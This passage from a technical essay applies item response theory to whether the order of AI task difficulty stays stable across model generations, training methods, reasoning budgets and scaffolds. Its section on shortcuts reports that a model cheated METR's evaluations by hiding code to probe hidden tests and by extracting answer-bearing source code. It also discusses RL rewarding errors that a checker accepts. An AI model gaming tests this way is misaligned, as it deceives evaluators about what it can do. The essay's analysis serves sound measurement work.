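Without the anchor items, an analyst could not tell which item's difficulty had changed. From X and Y alone, the analyst would know only that the gap between them had gone from 1 to −0.5, which would also happen if Y's difficulty had stayed the same and X had become 1.5 units harder.

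The order can also change between generations without any drift. For example, the 2PL curves of tasks A and B cross at an ability of 0.9. If older models are below 0.9 and newer ones above it, B will be easier for the older models and A for the newer ones, though neither task's parameters have changed. Separate Rasch fits for each generation would show this as drift. The difference matters because forecasters can try to estimate in advance the slopes that cause a crossing, while drift comes from something new about the models.

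### Telling drift from noise

Difficulty estimates from two model generations will differ somewhat even if the true difficulties have not changed. If an item's difficulty has a standard error of 0.3 in each generation, the difference between them has a standard error of √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42. A change would then have to exceed about 0.83 units to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In a benchmark of 1,000 stable items, about 50 would still exceed that threshold by chance.

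Split-half reliability, the agreement between two random groups of models from one generation, is the benchmark for judging whether the order as a whole has changed. Dividing the correlation between generations by the geometric mean of their reliabilities gives a rough estimate of what the correlation would be without noise. For example, if the correlation is 0.80 and both reliabilities are 0.90, the corrected correlation is 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89. The gap between that figure and 1 is an estimate of how much the order really changed.

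Dhar and colleagues used this kind of comparison to show that translating questions changes their order of difficulty by more than noise would explain. The same design would work for model generations, with release years in place of languages.

The groups also have to consist of different models. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of 2,000 items from the responses of 35 language models, then added two weaker models and estimated it again. The two difficulty orders had a rank correlation of 1.00, which is reassuring about the fit, but the order could hardly have changed because 35 of the 37 models were the same.

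### Comparisons by release date

Keao Xu's *Benchmark drift* (2026) addresses this question directly by examining how stable IRT parameters are across generations and architecture families of language models on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. It is a final project for a Stanford course, so it is weak evidence by itself. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) compare it with related work and list it as having no validation on held-out data and no matched controls.

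Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a more developed comparison in *CurveShift*, though they compare groups of tasks instead of individual ones. They split models at September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, and tested whether later models had improved more on hard tasks than their general ability would predict. They based difficulty on human timings or labels that did not depend on the results of the models under study.

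On METR's tasks, the gains seemed to have moved to longer work. The table shows how fast success rates rose, in percentage points per year, and how fast they would have risen after September 2024 if a single ability had grown and every task had kept its difficulty:

| Human time | Before | After | After, predicted with fixed difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31 |
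| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 26 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

Predictions that hold task difficulties fixed reproduce most of the shift because the curve relating ability to the chance of success is S-shaped. One extra unit of ability raises a 50% chance of success by 23 percentage points but a 95% chance by only 3, so the fastest gains move to harder tasks as models improve. The predictions correctly place these gains on tasks that take 15 to 60 minutes.

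The match is far from exact, though. The predictions were furthest off for tasks of one to four minutes, where models improved much more slowly than predicted. Models improved faster than predicted on tasks over four hours, which Meng and colleagues emphasise. Long tasks may therefore have become somewhat easier relative to short ones. METR's data cannot show whether the models or their scaffolds caused any such shift, because newer models nearly always ran with newer scaffolds. On the longest tasks, only one model from after September 2024 used a scaffold that was also in use before then.

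Meng and colleagues therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, where models write a program directly from the problem statement, without a scaffold. They had results for 66 models, 52 of them from the later period. The problems came with labels of easy (322 problems, with an overall success rate of 83%), medium (383, with 45%) and hard (350, with 18%). Their basic model adds one term to the Rasch formula:

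log-odds of success = θ − b + δ,

where δ applies only when a newer model attempts a hard problem. If difficulties have not drifted, δ is zero. To keep the hard problems from influencing the ability estimates, Meng and colleagues estimated θ from the easy and medium problems alone, then held it fixed while estimating δ.

The estimated δ is about +0.40, which means that hard problems are on average 0.4 units easier for a newer model than its results on the other problems would suggest. That difference is enough to raise a success rate from 18% to 25%.

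This figure assumes that hard problems have the same discrimination as the others. If their curves were steeper, stronger models would do unexpectedly well on them even without drift, and the data could not separate the two explanations. Meng and colleagues dealt with this by fixing the relative slope at several values. Their best estimate is that the curves for hard problems are flatter, with 0.83 times the slope of the others, which would raise δ to +0.74. The effect disappears only if the curves for hard problems are about 22% steeper.

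The effect is less certain to appear in a new family of models. The 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.67 if one imagines drawing new problems, but from −0.25 to 0.73 for new model families, because there are only eleven. Leaving out OpenAI's models reduces the estimate from 0.45 (before a small correction for bias) to 0.15. δ also depends on the source of the problems. It was 0.79 for problems from Codeforces and 0.30 for those from AtCoder, both programming contest sites.

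A shift of 0.4 log-odds units is too small to change the broad order. Success rates of 45% and 18% differ by 1.3 units, so the shift closes less than a third of the gap between medium and hard problems. Some problems near the boundary could change places, but the medium group remains easier overall. The study did not compare individual problems, so we don't know how much the order within the 350 hard ones changed, if at all.

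Repeating the analysis on new benchmarks is difficult because developers have withdrawn many of the older commercial models. When Meng and colleagues tried it on mathematics contests from 2025, each contest had results from at most two older models.

### Differences between model families

Zheng and Yang studied DIF between model families instead of generations. They used the results of 1,823 to 5,000 models on each of five benchmarks and sorted the models into the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They asked whether a leaderboard would rank the models differently without the items that favour particular families.

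They divided the models into two halves, keeping each uploader's models together. Using one half, they estimated how much better or worse each family did on each item than its general abilities would predict. An item's DIF was the gap between the most and least favoured families. They then kept the half of the items with the lowest DIF, balanced by subject and easiness, and used these items to score the other half of the models.

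The overall ranking barely moved. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was between 0.90 and 0.95. But among models from different families with scores within one percentage point of each other, many pairs changed places. Random subsets with the same number and mix of items show how many would do so anyway:

| Benchmark | Reversals with low-DIF items | Typical reversals with random items |
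|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the benchmarks, choosing low-DIF items reversed far more near-ties than choosing random items did. Differences between model families explain only part of this, because near-ties within the same family also reversed about 10 percentage points more often than with random items on these benchmarks. The size of the effect also depends on how one adjusts for ability. With a different fitting method, the excess on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 16.9 to 7.5 points.

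These reversals are in the ranking of models, not items. Two models with almost equal scores can change places because one happened to do well on the items that dropped out, even if the difficulty order differs little between families. A τ above 0.9 does not show that the difficulty order is stable either, because the order of items can change without showing up in total scores.

Zheng and Yang also estimated the family effects separately in the two halves. The two sets of estimates typically had a correlation between 0.31 and 0.59, depending on the benchmark. If an item was unusually hard for Llama models from one group of uploaders, it tended to be unusually hard for Llama models from the other group too. The difficulty order therefore really does differ between families. The differences are probably larger on a single ability scale, because Zheng and Yang estimated these effects after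 removing everything that 8 to 128 separate dimensions of ability could explain.

If next year's leading model comes from a different family, it may therefore solve some tasks out of order. Predicting which ones looks difficult. Zheng and Yang had two language models label the content of 250 high-DIF items and 250 similar low-DIF items, and none of the ten features they had specified in advance differed reliably between the groups.

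It is uncertain whether findings about model families also apply to generations. The family labels come from model names, so "Llama" covers every version of Llama, and users had modified many of the models. The order of difficulty might change more between generations than between families, because training methods advance, or less, because developers build on their own earlier work.

### Gains and losses between successive versions

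A new version of a model usually scores a little higher than the old one. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) examined how performance on individual questions changes when this happens. It compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Each model answered each question ten times. Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen.

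Cacioli adapted the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really improved. It divides the change in a question's success rate by the error one would expect from measuring it twice:

index = (p_new − p_old) / S.

A value above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. Across all questions, 79% showed no reliable change for Llama and 72% for Qwen, but both versions always got most of these stable questions right or always got them wrong. Without the questions that were always right or always wrong, only 38% showed no reliable change for Llama and 14% for Qwen. Qwen improved on 306 of its 652 remaining questions and deteriorated on 254, so its overall gain came from a surplus of only 52 questions.

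If these deteriorations are real, they are hard to reconcile with a fixed difficulty order. In the Rasch model, higher ability makes success more likely on every item, so the newer version should not get worse at any of them.

Some of the changes are probably noise. Cacioli used one value of S for all questions in a comparison, small enough that a difference of two answers in ten counted as reliable. If both versions answer a question correctly half the time, their scores would differ by at least that much by chance in about half of all comparisons. Cacioli considers the method conservative because using a separate S for each level of difficulty flagged more changes, but that does not fix the problem for questions of middling difficulty. The Llama figures are also inconsistent: one count gives 591 changed questions and another gives 426.

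Noise of this kind cannot explain the largest changes. For half of the changed Qwen questions, the share of correct answers rose or fell by at least 90 percentage points.

The figures of 38% and 14% exaggerate the instability for another reason. Cacioli removed questions that both versions always got right or both always got wrong, which are unchanged by definition, but kept those that went from never right to always right. Selecting questions by the older version's results alone is fairer. Qwen 2.5 answered 1,716 questions either right all ten times or wrong all ten times, and Qwen 3 repeated that result on 1,348 of them (79%). For Llama, the share was 73% (1,048 of 1,430).

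Llama's changes and Qwen's were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11 across the 431 questions that Cacioli could analyse in both comparisons. Llama 3.1 lost ground in physics, while Qwen 3 gained there and lost ground in law. A general shift in what new models find hard should have affected both pairs in the same way. These changes look more like peculiarities of individual models, which would mostly cancel out in a difficulty estimate based on many models.

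Averaging across models helps a forecaster less, because a task is solved as soon as the best available model can do it, and that single model has its own peculiarities. The average order of difficulty can therefore be stable while the order in which tasks are solved is irregular. This irregularity should matter less over a long period. When a new version scores two points higher than the old one, the general gain is small compared with the gains and losses on individual questions, but after several generations the general gain will be much larger.

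Cacioli also checked how well a single attempt per question would have detected changes between the two Llama models. It missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the questions it flagged had not reliably changed. A drift test that runs each model only once will therefore need many models to average out this noise.

*The Moving Target* found changes between model generations on five trustworthiness benchmarks. It covered three generations each of four lines of open chat models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). The average change from one generation to the next was well above the study's reference level for no change. This result concerns whether a trust score remains valid for a later model and has little bearing on which tasks are hard.

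### How a wide range of difficulty inflates a correlation

A high rank correlation between generations would seem to settle the question, but it can come almost entirely from comparing very easy items with very hard ones. Suppose a benchmark has an easy half and a hard half, and a new generation of models finds every item in the easy half easier than every item in the hard half. Within each half, the new order has nothing to do with the old one. The rank correlation is still about 0.75. With k groups of equal size instead of two, it is approximately

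1 − 1/k².

With ten groups, the number of bins Kordi and colleagues used, this gives a correlation of 0.99. Even a correlation that high can't be used to predict which of two tasks in the same group AI will solve first.

The same thing happens when difficulty varies smoothly. Let the older difficulties have a standard deviation s, and suppose each item then drifts by a random amount with standard deviation d. The ordinary correlation between old and new difficulties is

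r = s/√(s² + d²).

Here is the rank correlation for d = 1, if everything follows bell curves, along with the chance that two items half a unit apart keep their order:

| Spread of difficulties (s) | Rank correlation | Chance that two items half a unit apart keep their order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.97 | 64% |

Drift is the same in every row, so the correlation rises only because the benchmark includes a wider range of difficulty. Comparing two items of similar difficulty is no more reliable at the bottom of the table than at the top. Items three units apart have a 98% chance of keeping their order in every row.

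### A stable order or an effect of pooling

The evidence may show that the broad order of difficulty is stable across model generations, with some local reshuffling. The apparent stability could also come from pooling items that nearly every model solves with items that nearly every model fails. These two readings differ little on the facts, since a broad order that persists across generations is what makes a pooled correlation high, but they differ on how a forecaster may use that order.

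The evidence for the broad order is stronger. A single ability that rises while task difficulties stay fixed accounts for most of the shift in METR's data, and the drift on LiveCodeBench was small compared with the gap between its groups of problems. A forecaster can therefore say with some confidence that AI models will solve most medium problems before most hard ones, even if those models are newer than the ones used to estimate difficulty. The evidence is still narrow, because the cleanest comparison covers only competitive programming and one cutoff date in 2024.

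The pooling objection is stronger for tasks close in difficulty, as the tasks just beyond the reach of current models often are. Cacioli found large changes in both directions on individual questions, and Zheng and Yang found item differences between model families that reappeared in separate groups of models. Neither study compared whole generations, so neither gives a value for d, but their results make it risky to assume that d is small.

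A more informative test would leave out the easy and the impossible items and use only those that older models solved between 10% and 50% of the time. An analyst could estimate the difficulties of these items from many older and many newer models, then compare the two orders. Noise lowers correlations more in a narrow band, so the analyst should compare the correlation between generations with the split-half correlation in the same band. If the two correlations were close, a ranked list of the tasks models will solve next would be useful. If the correlation between generations were near zero, a forecaster should name groups of tasks without ranking the tasks within them.

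## What changes the order: training, reasoning length, tools and shortcuts

A difficulty ranking estimated from old models becomes inaccurate when new models improve faster at some kinds of task than at others. Multidimensional IRT allows for this by replacing the single ability θ with several abilities and weighting them differently for each item.

### Two abilities, two tasks

With two abilities, the Rasch formula becomes

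log-odds of success = k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − b,

where the loadings k₁ and k₂ set how much the item depends on each ability. In the simplest case, a coding task depends only on coding ability and a mathematics task only on mathematical ability:

- coding task: log-odds = θ(code) − 1
- mathematics task: log-odds = θ(maths) − 2

The table shows an invented model's chances of success before and after training that concentrates on mathematics, and the chances for a model that improved equally at both kinds of task.

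| Model | θ(code) | θ(maths) | Coding task | Mathematics task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 38% | 18% |
| After mathematics-heavy training | 0.7 | 3.0 | 43% | 73% |
| After balanced training | 3.0 | 3.0 | 88% | 73% |

Mathematics-heavy training reverses the order, even though it makes both tasks easier for the model and leaves their difficulty parameters (b) unchanged. The mathematics task is easier whenever θ(maths) exceeds θ(code) by more than 1, whatever the model's overall ability. To predict the order, a forecaster therefore has to predict how a model's abilities compare with each other, as well as their general level.

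Past results may not show that such a reversal is coming. If every earlier AI model had been equally good at coding and mathematics, a Rasch model with one ability would have fitted their results perfectly, and testing more AI models of the same kind would not have revealed that the tasks depend on two abilities. An analyst comparing separate Rasch fits for the old and new AI models would record the reversal as drift in item difficulty.

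### How many abilities benchmarks need

Researchers estimate the number of abilities with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that explain the correlations between test results. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to WILD, a dataset in which 65 models each answered all 109,564 items from 163 tasks. One factor explained almost 70% of the variance, and up to three factors were stronger than random data would produce.

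The extra abilities improved predictions only slightly within a benchmark. When Krumdick and colleagues predicted a model's score on a task from 128 of that task's items, the average error was 3.5 percentage points with the Rasch model and 3.4 with three abilities. The extra abilities helped more in predicting scores on tasks the model had not yet attempted. With 128 items from other tasks, the three-ability model had a smaller error than the 2PL model on every task, and the gap on the MATH benchmark was wider than with 16 items. So one ability may be enough to rank questions within a benchmark but not to compare questions from different fields.

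Even a rough description of how models perform on safety benchmarks needs more than one ability. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and used the 134 with complete results for the factor analysis. One factor explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.77 and −0.67. Training that makes a model more cautious would therefore make the harmful-request items easier for it and the harmless ones harder.

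*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, found two main abilities, safety and general reasoning, in the results of 100 models on 16 benchmarks. Scores on six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following all correlated with general reasoning. The correlation was 0.97 for MMLU-Pro but 0.70 for MATH, so general reasoning accounted for only about half of the variation in MATH scores. WMDP, which rewards models for *not* having dangerous knowledge, had a correlation of −0.89. Models with stronger general reasoning tend to score lower on a benchmark like that, so waiting for a stronger model will not get the remaining items solved.

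*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six structures of ability on results for more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The best predictions came from a structure with one general ability plus a separate ability for each of the six benchmarks. It had an AUC of 0.95 on held-out results, compared with 0.90 for a single ability.

The share of variance explained by the first factor depends on how widely the tested models differ in general ability, so a large first factor doesn't rule out changes in the order of tasks. Suppose coding and mathematical ability each consist of a shared general part and a separate part, and the separate parts have a standard deviation of 0.5. If general ability has a standard deviation of 2 across the models, one factor explains 97% of the variance. If the models are more alike and general ability has a standard deviation of 0.5,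 one factor explains 75%. The separate parts are the same size in both cases and can reorder the same tasks. WILD includes models ranging from half a billion parameters to large commercial ones, which favours a large first factor.

Krumdick and colleagues left explicit reasoning models out of their main analysis, and Ai2 used only models released by March 2025, so the studies may have missed abilities that vary between models because of newer training methods. In a post about their safety study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their item parameters are specific to one group of models and that future models will need a new calibration.

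### Telling a new order from a uniform gain

Under the Rasch model, raising ability by g units adds g to the log-odds of success on every item, but the gain in percentage points differs between items. A method that adds more percentage points on one group of tasks than on another may therefore have raised only general ability, so gains should be compared in log-odds.

Items that only the older model solves also help test whether a gain was uniform. Suppose two models each attempt every item once and the newer one is g units more able. The Rasch model then predicts that the newer model alone will solve e^g items for each item that the older model alone solves, or about seven to one at g = 2. A lopsided ratio is consistent with a uniform gain but does not prove one, since the newer model may still have gained much more on some items than on others.

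### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable answers, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This method suits mathematics and programming better than work that needs a human judge, so it could change the balance between a model's abilities much as in the invented example.

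Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released RL models with the models they started from. Each model answered each problem eight times under a fixed limit on tokens. Yang divided the change in success rate into three parts:

- Finishing: the RL model reaches an answer before the tokens run out more often.
- Reliability: its finished answers are right more often.
- Reach: it solves problems that the starting model finished and got wrong all eight times. Yang subtracts the reverse cases, since some of these wins are luck.

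Most of the change came from finishing more answers when limits were tight, and from solving problems more reliably when they were looser. Solving new problems never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and only about five (3.5%) still counted as newly solved after more attempts or a reading of the solutions.

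If this is typical, the tasks an RL model will solve reliably are mostly ones its starting model already solves occasionally. A forecaster with access to the starting model could find them by running it repeatedly. But the study is a single-author preprint, and all 20 starting models had already learned to reason at length, which may have left little for RL to add. Yang's main physics set included only problems that one particular starting model could sometimes solve, which limits how widely the result applies. However, a check on 671 unfiltered problems led to the same conclusion.

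*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a very different result for a model with 27 billion parameters that writes formal specifications of what a program should do. The model had up to 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, both before and after RL. Both versions solved 256 of the problems, the RL version alone solved another 33, the earlier version alone solved one, and neither solved the other ten. The RL version solved more problems within eight attempts than the earlier version did within 256. Here RL evidently increased the range of problems the model could solve, so repeated runs of the starting model would have missed many that the RL version solved.

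We would expect the same 33-to-1 ratio if all of these problems had become easier together and the 33 had been just out of reach, so the ratio does not show that RL changed their order. To find out, we would have to check whether the RL version also solved them in the order that the earlier version's results suggested.

There is better evidence that training changes the order between fields. All 20 RL models in Yang's study had trained on competition mathematics, and physics made up at most about 1% of the training problems for nearly every model whose developers disclosed the mix. Where the starting model already finished its answers, reliability added about 3 percentage points on physics and 8 on recent competition problems. These two figures come from slightly different groups of models and calculations, and the problems started at different success rates, so the gap suggests that the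 order moved but doesn't measure how far.

Hardy and colleagues found that post-training, which refines a model after its initial training on text, can raise scores on one benchmark while lowering them on another. An increase in a single ability cannot produce this pattern unless some items have negative discrimination. Their evidence covers whole benchmarks and many kinds of post-training, so it does not show that reinforcement learning in particular was the cause.

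### Longer reasoning at run time

Users can often choose how long a reasoning model may work before it answers. Running the same model with and without extended reasoning is a nearly ideal test of the effect of reasoning length, because the training stays the same.

The Korean exam results described earlier look like a nearly uniform gain when converted to log-odds. Based on the accuracies Park and colleagues report, extended reasoning raised average log-odds by 1.8 for the questions students found easiest, 1.6 for the middle group and 1.4 for the hardest. These are averages over many models and questions, so the small differences mean little. The three groups stayed in the same order, but the order of questions within each group could have changed.

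Krumdick and colleagues ran a smaller test of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimated its abilities from eight tasks, using item parameters learned from models without explicit reasoning, and predicted its scores on eight others. Allowing more reasoning did not make the predictions significantly worse. This suggests that reasoning changes a model's levels on abilities already in the fit. The result is weaker evidence that the order of tasks stays fixed, because the fit had three abilities and growth in one of them can reorder tasks.

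A limit on reasoning length can make some problems look much harder than they are. Yang selected problems on which an RL model had finished more often and scored higher than its starting model within 4,000 tokens. Under that limit, the starting model succeeded on 44% of attempts and the RL model on 68%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting model succeeded on 80%, so it could solve most of these problems but had been running out of tokens.

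Such limits affect some fields more than others. With a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, the five main starting models finished 12% to 65% of their physics answers and 56% to 90% of their answers on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. With 16,000 tokens, they finished 82% to 93% in physics and 92% to 97% on MATH-500. When the limit is short, the difficulty order partly reflects how long the solutions are, so raising the limit can change the order even if the models stay the same.

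Other evidence compares different models, so it mixes the effects of reasoning length and training. On the LiveCodeBench programming problems, Meng and colleagues split the models released after September 2024 into those trained to reason and the rest. Hard problems were 0.33 log-odds units easier for all the later models than expected from those models' other results, and a further 0.29 units easier for the reasoning models. This would be a real change in difficulty relative to the easier problems, but Meng and colleagues call the split exploratory, and the extra effect for reasoning models was slightly negative in an earlier, incomplete version of the data. Their dataset also includes Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking. Comparing each model's results on individual problems with and without thinking would better isolate the effect of reasoning.

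The *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) adds reasoning length to IRT. It estimates an ability and a speed for each model, with longer reasoning counted as slower. In mathematics, more able models were consistently slower. This correlation across models does not show that making a given model write more would improve its answers. Some items that barely separated models by accuracy did separate them by reasoning length. Length might therefore help distinguish between questions that every model fails, where accuracy is always zero, although nobody has yet shown that it predicts which question will be solved first.

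Models also improve at tasks without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes for Astra's 50% horizon under that restriction, on a set of tasks that the model has nearly saturated. Astra did much better on tasks that require a chain of steps, such as puzzles and look-ups that lead to further look-ups. If older models could do such tasks only by writing the steps down, the difficulty of these tasks without written reasoning has changed between generations. Showing how much of the gain was specific to them would require comparing item difficulties.

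### Tools and scaffolds

A tool helps most with tasks that need what it provides. Web search may turn a problem that depends on an obscure theorem into a routine one and do nothing for a self-contained puzzle. In the Rasch formula, this adds a separate benefit gᵢ for each item:

log-odds of success = θ − b + gᵢ.

The order stays the same if the gain gᵢ is equal for all items, as it is when an analyst adds a scaffold's ability to a model's. The order can change if the gains differ. For example, if search gives a gain of 3 units on the theorem problem and none on the puzzle, a theorem problem that started 2 units harder than the puzzle ends up 1 unit easier.

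Web search is the obvious explanation for why only ChatGPT Agent solved some FrontierMath problems, but that system also differed from the others in other ways. Confirming the explanation would require testing the same model with and without search.

A different scaffold, the software around a model, can raise the same model's score substantially. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one built around its developer's own features. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently AI systems learn to handle unfamiliar abstract environments. A forecaster using the first score would have expected a good part of the benchmark to remain unsolved until a better model arrived, but changing the software was enough. The two totals don't show whether the scaffold raised scores equally across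 environments, and a score of 99.9% leaves hardly any differences between environments to rank them by.

Past results on SWE-bench Verified are no better than METR's for separating the scaffold's effect from the model's, because scaffolds and models changed together in both. Meng and colleagues found a small extra gain of 2.3 percentage points per year on SWE-bench Verified's hardest tasks, but it was not statistically significant.

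### Leaked and similar items

Leaks change the order in which a model solves tasks, because a leaked item becomes easier for a model that has memorised it, while unleaked items of the same difficulty stay as hard as before. Success on a leaked item also does not extend to new tasks of the same difficulty, so it is a poor predictor of which tasks the model will solve next.

Meng and colleagues partly tested for the effect of leaked problems by repeating their LiveCodeBench analysis using only problems published after each model's release, which that model could not have trained on. About 15% of the results remained, from 39 models. The extra gain of newer models on hard problems was 0.67 in this subset, compared with 0.45 in the full data before a small correction. Leaks therefore probably do not explain the gain, and may have hidden part of it by helping the older models. But each model was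 tested on problems from a different period, and the problems may have changed over time, so Meng and colleagues treat the result as a check and not as an estimate free of contamination.

Training on similar items is harder to detect and classify. A model trained on thousands of contest problems may have learned general methods or only patterns specific to one kind of contest. Either would make contest problems easier relative to other tasks, but only general methods would help with an unfamiliar mathematical problem. A fair test therefore needs unfamiliar types of problems as well as new examples of the familiar type.

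### FrontierMath Tier 4 and Humanity's Last Exam

Two benchmarks of very hard questions appear to have switched their order of difficulty for AI between 2025 and 2026. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics, while Humanity's Last Exam covers many subjects. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI (2026) in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best models scored about 13% in early 2025 and about 61% by September 2026, though the 61% figure is less well documented than the Tier 4 results.

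This resembles the two-ability example, with mathematical ability improving faster than knowledge of other subjects, but the scores do not establish that, because averages can cross even when there is one ability and every item keeps its difficulty. Suppose every item in benchmark M has a difficulty of 3. In benchmark H, 11% of the items have a difficulty of −3, 51% have a difficulty of 3 and 38% have a difficulty of 9.

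| Ability of the best model | Score on M | Score on H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 13% |
| 6 | 95% | 61% |

M's score starts below H's and ends above it because M's items are about equally hard and become solvable at about the same time, whereas H has some very easy items and many very hard ones. The difficulty order of the individual items has not changed. With item-level results, an analyst could distinguish this case from a real reversal by checking whether particular questions in Humanity's Last Exam that used to be easier than particular Tier 4 problems are now harder.

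The comparison is also imperfect because the 5% refers to the original 50 problems, while the 98% refers to a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI released the corrected set in June 2026 after an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Removing or repairing impossible problems raises scores without any progress in AI, and any wrong answer keys left in Humanity's Last Exam would hold its score down. The early and late scores also come from different models with different tools and reasoning budgets. The rise from 5% to 98% is too large for these corrections to explain, but the size of the final gap between the two benchmarks is uncertain.

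### Shortcuts that pass for solutions

A task can also seem to be solved early because a model has found a way to pass the test without doing the work. Suppose a model has an ability of 1, and a task of difficulty 4 has a scoring program that the model can trick. Without the trick, the model succeeds 5% of the time. If the trick works in 60% of the remaining cases, the recorded success rate is 62%, and a Rasch fit would put the task's difficulty at about 0.5. The task would then seem easier than a task of difficulty 1.5 that the model solves 38% of the time without tricking the scoring program.

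METR (2026) ran into this problem on a large scale in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. The estimate of the 50% time horizon depended on how it scored those attempts:

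| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The choice of rule also affects how the model compares with others. At 11.3 hours it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, but at 270 hours it would be far ahead of both (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 2026). Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, METR judged that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models.

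Each of the three rules distorts the order of tasks differently. Counting cheating as success puts tasks with weak scoring programs too early in the order, however hard the intended work is. Counting it as failure can make a task look too hard, because the model might have solved it honestly. For example, if a model of ability 1 cheats on half of its attempts at a task of difficulty 0, its recorded success rate drops from 73% to 37%, and the task looks about as hard as one of difficulty 1.5. Discarding the attempts leaves less data in the response matrix for tasks where cheating is common. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left no data on several informative long tasks.

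The amount of cheating on a task can also vary. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can influence it. Training can increase it, because RL with an imperfect checking program rewards wrong answers that the program accepts along with right ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment with a language model in which the program's reward rose while actual correctness fell. It also proves that even the complete record of training can be insufficient to tell correct answers from accepted errors. A developer or forecaster who sees only passes and failures has similar difficulty telling them apart.

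Tasks look hard when their tests reject correct solutions, so a forecaster has to read the unsolved ones. Because models can also pass by using shortcuts, the forecaster has to inspect the first successes too, ideally by checking the solution against a second set of tests that the model could not access. If the solution fails those tests, the original success reflects a flaw in the scoring program, and the task should count as unsolved until a model does the intended work.

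## From a difficulty order to a forecast date

A difficulty order ranks tasks but contains no dates. To get dates, a forecaster also has to predict how fast the best AI model's ability will rise. The simplest prediction is a straight line:

θ(t) = θ₀ + gt,

where θ₀ is the best model's ability today, t is the number of years from now, and g is the gain in ability per year.

### The date formula

A task falls when the best model's ability reaches the level needed for the required chance of success q, which is b + ln(q/(1 − q))/a in the 2PL model. Setting θ₀ + gt equal to that level and solving for t gives

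t = (b + ln(q/(1 − q))/a − θ₀)/g.

Take task A (a = 2, b = 1.0) and task B (a = 0.5, b = 1.3), whose curves cross at an ability of 0.9. If the best model's ability is 0 today and rises by one unit a year, the formula gives these dates:

| Standard of success | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 1.7 years | 4.1 years |

The two tasks reach 50% less than four months apart, but B reaches 80% more than two years after A.

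An error in the ability trend affects the forecast for every task. If ability rises half as fast as expected, AI will take twice as long to solve each one. If today's ability is lower than the forecaster thinks, all the dates will be later by the same amount. The order stays the same in both cases, so a forecaster can be right about which task AI will solve first and badly wrong about when.

Errors in a task's own parameters can change both its date and its place in the order. The slope a has no effect on the 50% date, because ln(q/(1 − q)) is zero at q = 0.5, but it has a large effect on the 80% date. B would reach 80% after 4.8 years if its slope were 0.4 instead of 0.5, and after 3.3 years if it were 0.7. Slopes are the least stable estimates in a 2PL fit, so 80% dates are less certain than 50% dates.

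### How often two tasks are in the right order

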